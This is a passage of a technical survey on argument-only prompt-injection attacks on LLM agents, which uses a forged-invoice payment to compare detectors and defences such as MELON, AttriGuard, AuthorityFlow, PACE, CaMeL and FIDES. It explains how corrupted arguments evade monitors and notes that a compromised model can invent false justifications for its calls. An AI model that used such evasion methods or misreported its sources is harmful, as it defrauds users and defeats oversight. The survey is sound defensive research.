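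Such a detector can look better than this in practice for two reasons. First, if attackers prefer payments to calendar entries, a detector that flags every payment will catch a disproportionate share of attacks, but it still can't tell a corrupted payment from a legitimate one. Second, planted text can have side effects, such as an extra search before the payment. That would change x, so the run would no longer fit the strict definition of an argument-only attack.

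The derivation only partly explains the AgentPI result, because some of the defences do check arguments. Progent's rules, for instance, can restrict the values in a call, but a person or model still has to write a rule that excludes the wrong value. If the user never typed the amount on Harlow's invoice, a rule written before the agent opens the invoice can cap the payment but cannot require it to be £240.

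### A limit on any detector

The argument about tool names is an extreme case of a general limit. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state it for a monitor that watches a running program, but it holds for a detector of any kind. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of what the detector sees in clean runs, and P₁ the distribution of what it sees in attacked runs. Then:

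**detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀)**

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The bound holds because "the detector raises an alarm" is itself an event, with probability P₁(alarm) in attacked runs and P₀(alarm) in clean ones, so the gap between those two probabilities cannot exceed TV.

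Suppose two households use a detector that checks only whether the user has dealt with the recipient's account before. One household mostly pays regular bills, while the other is renovating and often pays new tradespeople.

| Recipient's account | Attacked payments | Honest payments, regular bills | Honest payments, renovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved payee | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Paid before but not saved | 10% | 15% | 10% |
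| Never paid before | 80% | 5% | 70% |

For the first household, the differences are 70, 5 and 75 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.75. A detector that flags every payment to a new account catches 80% of attacks and flags 5% of honest payments. That gap of 75 points is the largest the bound allows. For the second household, the differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.10. The same rule catches 80% of attacks but flags 70% of honest payments.

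If the renovating household accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bound implies that no detector with this view can catch more than 11% of attacks. Even the best available strategy falls well short of that limit. It flags one new-account payment in 70 at random and catches about 1.1% of attacks.

Whether a detector can reach the ceiling at every false-alarm rate depends on the two distributions. An earlier paper, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), applied the same bound to telling human writing from machine writing, and constructed a case in which a detector reaches it exactly. The paper also shows that the chance of a detector scoring a random positive case above a random negative one is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the distance between the two distributions. This limit is about 0.97 for the first household and 0.595 for the second, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

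The distance depends on the detector's evidence as well as on the attack, so better evidence can raise it. Cao and colleagues note that the bound covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. Suppose the designer gives the detector the bank's payee list, which includes Harlow's account. The detector can then check whether the recipient in the call matches the saved one. In this simple case, the two match in every honest run and in no attacked run, so the distance rises to 1 and perfect detection becomes possible. But if the attacker instead changes the amount from £240 to £250, and the household's bills vary by hundreds of pounds, comparing the amount with past bills gives the detector almost no evidence of the attack, even though it sees the corrupted value.

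Their own experiments tested changes in the environment rather than attacks, but the results show how much the choice of evidence can matter. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, along with checks meant to detect failures. After the researchers changed the environment, the checks written by one agent, Codex, missed between 52% and 89% of the resulting failures in four of the five kinds of task. The failures were visible in the programs' execution records, which the checks mostly ignored. When the researchers added randomly chosen relationships from those records to the checks for one video game, the share of missed failures fell from 51% with one added relationship to 3.6% with 32.

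Using wider evidence also led to false alarms, however. A general monitor that compared each run with records of normal ones missed few failures in three of the five settings, but in those three it also flagged 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked after a change. It had learned to detect changes but not to tell which ones did harm. A payment detector could easily raise the same kind of false alarm when Harlow really does move to another bank.

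### The precedent in ordinary software

A closely related problem arose in computer security two decades ago. Attackers who found a memory bug in a program usually overwrote its control data, the stored addresses that determine which instruction runs next, to make it run code of their choice. Many defences therefore protected the program's control flow. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, showed that attackers could corrupt other data without changing control flow. The researchers built working attacks on widely used kinds of server, including FTP, SSH, Telnet and web servers, and gained the same privileges as a conventional attack would.

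Their attack on a file server is almost an argument-only attack. The server briefly takes administrator rights for one operation, then sends the operating system a request to switch back to the logged-in user's identity. The attack changed the server's stored copy of the user's identity number to 0, the administrator's number. The server still made the usual request at the usual point, but with the wrong number, so it kept its administrator rights.

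Chen and colleagues then went through the defences of the time, and their analysis anticipates much of the current work on agents. Intrusion detectors that learned a program's normal sequence of system calls (requests to the operating system) would most likely miss these attacks. Detectors that learned the normal arguments of those calls might catch some, such as a web server that suddenly starts a command shell. They would miss the attack on the file server unless they also took account of where in the program the call occurred. One reason may be that 0 was not an unusual value, since the server's code legitimately switches to it in 18 places. And in the attack on the SSH server, which corrupted a stored record of whether the user had logged in, no system call had an altered argument at all. (That demonstration was incomplete, because the researchers had the server skip a checksum test.)

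Tracking data from outside the program looked more promising to them. A tool called TaintCheck could keep such data out of the arguments of system calls, which would stop some of the attacks. But it would also raise false alarms, because some programs put outside data there for good reasons, and it slowed programs down by a factor of 5 to 37. The slowdown came from emulating a processor, so it need not affect an agent, but the false alarms would also affect honest payments like Harlow's.

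Chen and colleagues expected attackers to adopt these methods once better defences had closed off the easier ones. Attackers who target agents now have the same incentive, because models and permission rules stop most attempts to make an agent call the wrong tool. In 2005 the main obstacle was that an attacker needed detailed knowledge of each program. The researchers themselves gave up on the mail server Sendmail because they did not know it well enough. That obstacle is lower for agents, since Gong and colleagues had a language model write their attacks, although the model did have the details of each task.

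The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Every attack in the 2005 paper depended on a memory bug, so a program without such bugs would have been immune, though the tools for removing them were slow and hard to apply to existing code. There is no such bug to remove when an agent reads an amount from an invoice, because the user asked it to do that.

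## Can an argument be traced to a source entitled to set it?

Honest values also come from text that outsiders wrote, so a detector has to determine both where a value came from and whether its sources had the authority to set it. If the Harlow email contains both an honest £240 and a forged account number, the two values have the same provenance, and the detector can distinguish them only by checking whether the email had the authority to set each one.

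*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) takes three finer categories of provenance from database research. Where-provenance is the place a value originates, why-provenance is the set of records that justify it, and how-provenance is the steps that produced it. If the user asks the agent to pay half of Harlow's bill, the £120 it pays originates in the invoice, the invoice and the request together justify it, and dividing by two produced it. Provenance alone can expose a value that the model made up, because the value has no valid path back to anything the model read, but a forged account number does have such a path, which leads to the attacker's email.

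Provenance records also differ in reliability. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links that the surrounding software logs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. Whether an email determined the recipient usually has to be inferred, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

### Matching the value against what the agent has read

A text search takes the least computation. The detector looks for the recipient's account number in the request, the payee list and every tool result. If 9020 appears only in an email, the email is the likely source. This works well for account numbers, addresses and file paths because they are distinctive and agents usually copy them exactly.

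Searching for an argument's value in its possible sources works badly for short or derived values. The number 420 might appear in an old bank record that has nothing to do with Harlow, and a detector that attributes the value to the most trusted match would then accept a forged £420. Attributing it to the least trusted match avoids that error but flags honest values that an outsider's text happens to repeat. When the agent calculates, rounds or translates a value, the search may find no match.

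*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor that looks for an exact match first, then applies rules for well-understood transformations, and then uses a language-model classifier for whatever is still ambiguous. If confidence is low or the argument is sensitive, PACT falls back on the less trusted label. On 20 real tools, it identified the provenance correctly 77.4% of the time. The fallback should turn many errors into false alarms instead of missed attacks, but an error rate of nearly one in four is high for a monitor that checks every call.

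### Asking the agent or a second model

A detector could ask the agent where it got the account number. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, consider this unsafe because a compromised model can invent a justification for a malicious call after the fact. *From Agent Traces to Trust* also rates declared links as the weakest kind, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. Ordinary software can catch some false reports. If the agent says 9020 came from the payee list, a lookup will show that the list does not contain it. But when a source does contain the value, a lookup can't confirm that the agent used that source.

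Wang and Li (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, account for the possibility that an attacker manipulates attributions. Their defence, AuthGraph, builds one graph of where the information in a run came from and another of which sources the user's intent authorises. It builds the second graph in a separate context that contains no outside text, so the attacker can't influence it. A mismatch between the graphs in either the tool or the source of a parameter indicates an attack. The first graph remains the weak point, because a false attribution to an authorised source could make the two graphs agree.

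The detector can also have a second model reconstruct from the transcript how the agent arrived at the value. This model has no earlier action of its own to justify, and it can follow a calculation or paraphrase that a text search would miss. But it reads the same planted text as the agent did, and it also makes mistakes. AuthorityFlow, described below, depends on such a model.

### Re-running the agent without the user's request

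An experiment can provide better evidence of influence than anyone's reading of the transcript. The defence changes part of what the agent read, runs it again and compares the calls. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request and keep the tool results. Their reasoning is that a hijacked agent no longer depends on what the user asked for. For a successful attack, they expect:

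**P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)**

At each step, MELON starts a second run that replaces the user's request with the neutral task of summarising the supplied text and carrying out any instructions in it. MELON stores the tool calls from this run in a cache, because the two runs may reach the attacker's action at different steps. A text-embedding model converts each call into a vector, and MELON raises an alarm if a pending call has a similarity above 0.8 to any cached call.

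On *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four conventional attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. Benign utility fell from 80.41% to 68.04%, and the false-alarm rate was 9.28%, or nine of 97 tasks. In all nine, the user asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms reflect real security risks. They may be right, but the alarms still block the agent from doing what the user asked.

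MELON has more trouble detecting false facts than commands. If an email merely states that Harlow has a new account, nothing in the masked run prompts a payment, so the cache contains no matching payment and the corrupted call goes through. A legitimate invoice could cause a false alarm, because it requests a payment that the masked run might then make.

The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to a version that combines n masked runs with different neutral tasks. Let θ be the alarm threshold, μ_B the average similarity score for honest calls and μ_V the average for attacked ones. If μ_B < θ < μ_V, then:

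- **False-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)**
- **Miss rate ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)**

With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and averages of 0.3 and 0.7, both bounds equal e⁻⁸, or about 3 in 10,000. The paper gives a slightly lower figure. The bounds assume that the runs err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same tool results in every run. They also don't apply to attacks in which a false fact leaves the masked run with nothing to do. Their average similarity would fall below the threshold, so adding runs would make a miss more likely.

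### Re-running the agent with weaker outside text

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and rewrites the outside text instead. The aim is to remove the text's power to steer the agent while preserving its facts. He and colleagues define the "control effect" of outside text on a call c as:

**CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)**

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call given everything it has read, and p₀(c) is the probability when outside text can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. If p(c) is much larger than p₀(c), steering produced the call. Commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent once more and checks whether it still makes the call.

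AttriGuard uses an auxiliary model to turn structured data into plain prose, then to change text that addresses the reader into third-person statements. A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary. The agent then runs a second time on the rewritten text, with its earlier actions kept fixed so that differences come mainly from the rewriting. AttriGuard allows an original call if the second run contains a call to the same tool with identical arguments. If only the tool matches, a language-model judge compares the calls with the user's request and decides whether to allow the original. AttriGuard replaces a blocked call's result with a warning and lets the agent continue.

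AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks on *AgentDojo* to zero on both models that He and colleagues used to compare defences. Benign utility fell from 59.78% to 54.35% on Llama 3.3 70B but rose on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Runs took about three times as long. He and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence, saw its decisions and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. On Gemini, that attacker succeeded in 6.56% of cases against AttriGuard and 81.97% against MELON.

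Every successful attack on AttriGuard had the same goal, visiting a particular website for more information, which could pass for part of the user's task. An argument-only attack resembles the user's task even more closely. He et al. recognise that attacks on the arguments of permitted tools are harder to stop, and they exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine a critical argument. They also exclude attacks that only change the text the agent writes. The two exclusions removed 62 of the 944 attack cases.

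### Why re-running says little about a value from outside

In the delegated version of the Harlow payment, the correct account number appears only on the invoice. The attacker forges the invoice but puts no command in it. The table compares the likely results of three kinds of re-run.

| Change to the second run | Honest payment to 4471 | Corrupted payment to 9020 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the invoice | Call changes, because the agent has no account number | Call changes, for the same reason |
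| Reword the invoice but keep its facts | Call survives | Call survives |
| Remove the user's request | Depends on whether the invoice prompts a payment | Depends on whether the invoice prompts a payment |

Every row gives the same result for the honest payment and the corrupted one. The distance between the two distributions in the earlier bound on detectors is close to zero, so no threshold will help. Re-running is more useful when there is a recorded value. Without the attacker's email, the agent would take 4471 from the payee list, and the change of recipient would expose the attack. But comparing the call directly with the payee list would also expose it, with less work.

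*Influence Is Not Authority* tested this problem with 24 matched cases. Each case moved one required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, without changing the action or its authorisation. The test used a score modelled on the CausalArmor defence, which removes each source in turn and measures how much support the proposed call loses. The score is the user's support minus that of untrusted sources, so a lower score looks more like an attack. Moving the value lowered the score in all 24 cases under both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma.

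Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one lowered the score by only 0.53 and 0.46 on average. The score therefore contained some information about attacks, but a harmless change of source affected it about twice as much. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms on the tested cases, the detector caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

In the same paper's test on matched actions, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer unauthorised blocks to 14.6 points more, so the higher rate for authorised actions could be chance. The exact-match rule contributed to the gap by letting 138 of 240 unauthorised calls through without review, compared with 70 of 240 authorised calls. The judge was stricter with the unauthorised calls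 that reached it, blocking 86 of 101, but it also blocked 112 of 169 authorised ones.

AttriGuard did better in live runs on 14 tasks, where the unauthorised outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2. The planted text in those runs was a directive that conflicted with the user's request, which is the kind of steering AttriGuard is designed to weaken. But Wang, Ma and colleagues found that most attacks in *FactAuthBench* still succeeded against both MELON and AttriGuard when the agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B.

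### Fixed rules for each argument

Once a detector has estimated a value's source, it needs a rule for which arguments that source may set. PACT assigns each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and gives each role a minimum level of trust. It ranks sources from trusted constants at the top, through the user and ordinary tool outputs, to external content at the bottom. A value derived from several sources takes the lowest trust level among them. If the user asks the agent to email a summary of a web page, the page can supply the message body but not the recipient's address.

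When Fan and colleagues supplied perfect provenance, PACT stopped every attack and completed every task in test suites that mixed trusted and untrusted sources. With automatic provenance and automatically assigned roles, it still stopped every attack on *AgentDojo* for the three strongest of five models, but the agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to wrong roles and provenance. A fixed role also doesn't change with the task, even though the same invoice might be entitled to set the recipient for one user and not for another.

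### How AuthorityFlow checks an argument

Wang, Ma and colleagues developed AuthorityFlow, a defence that derives its rules from each request. It first divides tool results into source spans, r₁ to rₙ. All the text in a span has the same origin, and the same people can edit it. An email needs at least two spans, one for the sender and one for the body. AuthorityFlow then assigns each span r a base authority B(r) of high, low or unknown, using the tool's documentation and the field's meaning, so an email's claim to be official does not raise its authority.

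Next, AuthorityFlow combines the user's task T, the tool documentation, the spans and their base authority into a relation between sources and facts:

**A_T(r, f) = 1 if source r may support fact f under task T, and 0 otherwise**

AuthorityFlow freezes this relation before it checks any argument, so neither a plausible account number nor a later explanation from the agent can change the rules used in the check.

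When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow works out the facts f₁ to fₘ on which each argument θ depends, including intermediate ones. For each fact fᵢ it collects the evidence Eᵢ and records the spans that contain it. This produces a chain:

**span r → evidence Eᵢ → fact fᵢ → argument θ**

Each fact must pass two tests. The support test, S(Eᵢ, fᵢ), equals 1 if the evidence establishes the fact when taken at face value. The authorisation test, Auth(Eᵢ, fᵢ), equals 1 if the frozen relation allows every span behind the evidence to support that fact. Writing ∧ for "and", the decision is:

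**V(fᵢ) = S(Eᵢ, fᵢ) ∧ Auth(Eᵢ, fᵢ)**

**V(θ) = V(f₁) ∧ V(f₂) ∧ … ∧ V(fₘ)**

The call runs only if V(θ) = 1 for every sensitive argument.

### The Harlow payment under AuthorityFlow

In the recorded-value version of the payment, the user names Harlow Plumbing and the bank's payee list contains the account ending in 4471. A sensible frozen relation would include these permissions:

| Source | Base authority | Facts it may support |
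|---|---|---|
| User's request | High | Which payee the user means |
| Bank's payee record | High | The payee's account number |
| Body of the invoice email | Low | The amount and the due date |

Suppose the attacker's text leads the agent to propose 9020 as the recipient. That value depends on two facts: the user means Harlow Plumbing, and Harlow's account ends in 9020. The user's request supports the first fact and has authority over it. The evidence for the second is the email body, which states 9020, so S = 1. But the email has no authority over account numbers, so Auth = 0 and AuthorityFlow blocks the call.

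If the tracing step wrongly cites the payee record as the source, Auth = 1. But the record contains 4471, so S = 0 and the call still fails. The correct account number passes both tests. The £240 from the invoice also passes both, even though the email has low base authority, because the task requires the agent to get the amount from the invoice. A forged £420 in the invoice would also pass.

Intermediate facts matter when the attacker influences a choice between two genuine records, as in the earlier example of the saved payee Harlow Plumbing Supplies. AuthorityFlow can catch that attack if it also traces the intermediate fact "the user meant this payee", because the only evidence for that fact is in the email.

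### What each part contributes

Wang, Ma and colleagues removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time and repeated the test on the 144 pairs in *FactAuthBench*, using Qwen3.6-27B as the agent.

| Part removed | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.64% | 9.03% |
| Source authorisation | 86.81% | 62.50% |
| Support test | 84.03% | 28.47% |
| Task-specific authority | 59.72% | 7.64% |
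| Tracing of intermediate facts | 56.94% | 11.81% |

Removing source authorisation raised the attack success rate the most, from 9.03% to 62.50%. A system that checks only whether some text supports a value will accept an attacker's text. Removing the support test raised the rate to 28.47%, probably because a call could pass by citing an authorised record that did not contain the proposed value.

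Task-specific authority mainly helps the agent complete benign tasks. When fixed trust levels replaced it, benign utility fell from 82.64% to 59.72%, while the number of successful attacks changed by only two out of 144 cases. Tracing intermediate facts had a similar effect, since without it AuthorityFlow blocked many legitimate values that took more than one step to derive.

The frozen relation has a weakness that these experiments do not isolate. AuthorityFlow needs the source spans to build the relation, and some of those spans contain the attacker's text. If a model reads that text while assigning permissions, it could grant the wrong ones, and freezing the relation would preserve the mistake. AuthGraph avoids this risk by building its rules in a clean context, without the tool results, but those rules may be too general to cover what the agent finds.

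### Reliance on a verifier model

AuthorityFlow's performance depends heavily on which auxiliary language model it uses for verification. The attack success rate was 9.03% with Qwen3.6-27B, 15.28% with GPT-4o and 24.31% with Llama 3.3 70B. The two weaker verifiers also interfered more with honest work, lowering benign utility to 75.69% with GPT-4o and 62.50% with Llama. Making a poor verifier stricter is therefore not enough to fix it.

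Differences in the verifiers' reasoning ability seem to explain the decline better than a mismatch between the verifier and the agent, and Qwen3.6-27B is the newest of the three verifiers. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may come from such a mismatch, since the agent ran on Qwen in all three tests. But when the agent ran on GPT-4o and the verifier was the default Qwen model, AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate from 57.64% to 5.56%, about the same 90% reduction as when both were Qwen.

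An attacker could also write text aimed at the verifier instead of the agent. Wang, Ma and colleagues report no such test and list robustness to adversarial reasoning as future work. In tests by He and colleagues, an adaptive attacker tried to manipulate AttriGuard's auxiliary models but failed, which the researchers attribute to the models' short contexts and narrow instructions. AuthorityFlow's verifier has to follow whole derivations through the tool results, so it may give an attacker more opportunities.

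### Permissions that the email cannot change

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to ordinary software, with no language model in the checking logic. It turns the user's request into capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions to do specific things. Each capability limits the purpose, resource, arguments and budget, sets an expiry time, and restricts how far the agent may pass the permission on. PACE creates capabilities from the authenticated request alone, so planted text cannot create or widen one.

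Just before a tool runs, PACE freezes the call's arguments and looks each one up in a map of values already seen in the run. If it finds a match, it links the argument to that value's history; otherwise it starts a new record. PACE then runs a path check, which looks for recorded routes by which untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect and finds the minimum cut that would block them. It also runs an effect check, which works out what the call would do and tests this against nine conditions, including whether a capability covers the effect and whether the call stays within budget.

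Li, Wang and colleagues describe two configurations. The certified one runs a call only if its final version passes both the path check and the effect check, and their proof of separation from untrusted data applies to this configuration. All the experiments used a more permissive configuration, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. It can also release low-impact calls and repair others without checking them again. The experiments therefore do not measure how well the certified configuration performs.

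Across eight benchmarks and three models, the permissive version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On *AgentDojo*, the success rate of the worst group of attacks fell from 48.0% to zero with Qwen3.8-27B and from 100% to 8.11% with GPT-5.6 Luna, while utility fell by less than three percentage points. In a small adaptive test, the attacker reached 21 of 30 targets without the defence and none with it, though the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the defence extends to 11.4%.

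In an experiment on 1,167 cases with Qwen3.8-27B, most of the security came from checking permissions. On the AgentDojo cases, the path check and the effect check each reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero when used alone. But utility fell from 76.8% with no defence to 13.6% with the path check and 64.6% with the effect check. On AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls. Outside data influences so much of an agent's ordinary work that blocking this influence also stops legitimate work. Even the full system halved utility on the AgentDyn cases, from 66.7% to 33.3%, although the loss on the complete benchmark was under three points.

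Many attacks in these benchmarks add an action the user never requested, so the results are only indirect evidence about argument-only attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues also prepared policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark, and a bank or software company would have to do the same for its own tools. The request for the Harlow payment names a payee but contains no account number, so PACE would need a trusted lookup to link the payee to an account number.

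Replacing the language model with software does not solve the problem of derived values either. If the agent halves a forged total, the result may match nothing in PACE's map and start a new record with no link to the email. Li, Wang and colleagues prove complete tracking only for a class of flows that excludes values the model has recomposed in this way.

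## Can data-flow tracking keep untrusted values out of sensitive arguments?

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data on entry and passes the label to everything the software computes from it. If the agent halves or rounds a forged total from an email, the result still carries the email's label, whereas a search for the new value in the agent's sources can fail. Tracking can guarantee that untrusted values stay out of sensitive arguments, but only for arguments that somebody has written a rule for, and enforcing the rule blocks many legitimate tasks.

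### Labels and how they combine

The theory dates from 1976, when Dorothy Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. *From Agent Traces to Trust* counts that paper among the foundations of current work on recording what agents do. A lattice is a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining any two of them. The simplest one for this purpose has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, place T below U. The combining operation, called the join and written ⊔, gives the lowest label that is at least as high as both inputs:

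**T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U**

One untrusted ingredient is therefore enough to make the result untrusted. The usual name for the label U is taint.

According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), compiler researchers have studied taint analysis since the 1970s. The analysis labels data by origin, carries the labels through the program's computations, and reports a violation if tainted (untrusted) data reaches a sensitive operation without passing through a sanitiser, which is code that checks or cleans it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists C programs, operating-system kernels and web applications among the software researchers have examined for such flaws. A typical flaw is a website inserting a visitor's text into a database command. A sanitiser can fix that by neutralising special characters, but it can't stop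 a forged account number, because the number is well-formed.

Labels can also carry more detail than "trusted" or "untrusted". Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written to a piece of data, so combining two pieces merges their lists. For secrets, the label lists the permitted readers, and combining two pieces keeps only the people on both lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. Tracking these labels can therefore catch leaks as well as wrong values.

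### The Harlow payment with labels

In the recorded version of the Harlow payment, the bank's payee list holds the correct account. The user's request and the payee list are trusted, but the body of the invoice email is not.

| Argument | What it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient 4471 | Name in the request, number in the payee list | T ⊔ T = T |
| Recipient 9020 | Name in the request, number in the email | T ⊔ U = U |
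| Amount £240 | The email | U |
| Amount £120, if the user asks to pay half | "Half" in the request, total in the email | T ⊔ U = U |

A policy then sets the highest label that each argument may carry. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write ℓ for the label on the decision to call a tool and ℓᵢ for the label on its i-th argument, with π and πᵢ as the limits that the policy sets. The call may run only if:

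**ℓ ⊑ π, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i**

The symbol ⊑ means "no higher than". If the policy for `send_money` requires T for the recipient and accepts U for the amount and date, the honest payment to 4471 passes and the payment to 9020 does not. No model has to judge whether either account looks plausible. But a forged amount of £420 would also pass, because it has the same label as the real £240.

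Requiring T for the amount as well would block the forged £420, but also every genuine bill whose amount the user had not typed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as a sample policy: never call `send_money` with a tainted recipient or a tainted amount. This policy might suit a user who always types the amount. It is set for the tool and stays the same for every request, unlike the task-specific authority that AuthorityFlow works out.

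### Why taint spreads once a model has read untrusted text

The table applies only if the tracker can determine where each argument came from. In an ordinary program, it can do this by following each instruction. A language model, however, produces each output from its entire context, and nothing outside the model shows which parts influenced that output. To be safe, the tracker must assume that every part did and label the output with the join of all the labels in the context.

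Everything the agent writes after reading the invoice is therefore labeled untrusted, including the account number ending in 4471, even if the agent copied it exactly from the payee list. This over-tainting gives the legitimate and corrupted payments identical labels on every argument, so a policy based on those labels has to block both or allow both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of information flow in agents, describes the same problem with an email tool that checks labels before sending. An ordinary tool-calling agent could not use the tool because the check would always fail.

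Over-tainting also occurs when the tracker works at the operating-system level. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which tracks secrets rather than untrusted text. If a command reads a secret file, its output taints the agent's process, which then taints every command it starts for the rest of the session. Argus handles this by letting tainted processes send data only to destinations that follow from the user's intent.

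A tracker can also make the opposite error and drop the label too early. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out that taint markers disappear once a value enters the model's conversation, for example through printing or summarising. The tracker then misses attacks, but keeping the label raises false alarms. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid this trade-off for many tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

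### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second model reads untrusted content. Nikolaou and colleagues explain how CaMeL adds labels to this design. Applied to the Harlow payment, it would work as follows:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and no outside content. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the October invoice, extract the amount and due date, look up Harlow Plumbing among the payees, send the money.
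2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches a record to each value, called a capability, that lists the value's sources and who may read it.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns the amount and the date in a fixed format. The interpreter stores them in variables, still with the email's label, and the planning model never sees them.
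4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. The policy is a Python function that receives the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

A command hidden in the invoice can't add a second payment, because it never reaches the model that wrote the program. It can only alter the value of a variable, as Nikolaou and colleagues put it, but that is enough for an argument-only attack.

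They illustrate the danger with a three-line program that reads the messages in a channel, gets Bob's email address from the quarantined model, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who posts a false address for Bob in the channel receives the message, even though the program runs exactly as written. A planner that expects invoices to state an account number could also write a program that reads Harlow's from the email, and that program would pay 9020. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) list such attacks under "malicious data injection", separately from injected instructions. One of their examples is an attacker-supplied value for a sensitive financial parameter.

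The fixed plan protects only the choice of tools, so the labels have to protect the values. Bob's address keeps the channel's label after the quarantined model extracts it, and a policy can refuse to send to an untrusted address. This works only if the policy covers the right argument. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, a quarantined model extracts a recipient from an untrusted email, and the address correctly stays untrusted. But the policy requires a trusted subject and body, not a trusted recipient, so the call passes the check.

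CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, does some of this checking before the program runs. The program already shows where each argument will come from, so a checker can find a forbidden data flow into `send_money` before the agent opens the mailbox. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and uses a standard verification tool to look for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model to get a new program. In the Harlow case, the new program might look up the payee instead of reading the account number from the invoice. The checker assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

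CaMeL also restricts what an agent can do. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which rules out requests such as "do whatever is on my to-do list". According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, CaMeL's restricted Python has no user-defined or recursive functions. The language may still be too permissive, because *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic typing and use of exceptions for control flow make strong information-flow guarantees hard to prove. It recommends a purpose-built language instead.

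### FIDES: a planner that may look, at a price

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent decide each step as it goes. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date and authenticated sender, with placeholders for the subject and body.

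The planner can then pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about it and receive the answer in another variable. It can also open the variable and read the contents, but this taints the conversation, so the planner may lose access to tools that require a trusted context.

One compromise is to ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no because it carries only one bit of the attacker's influence. One bit cannot encode a command or an account number, but it could let the attacker choose between two saved payees if the planner asks whether the bill came from Harlow Plumbing or Harlow Plumbing Supplies.

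Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo*, mainly with GPT-4o, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
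| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

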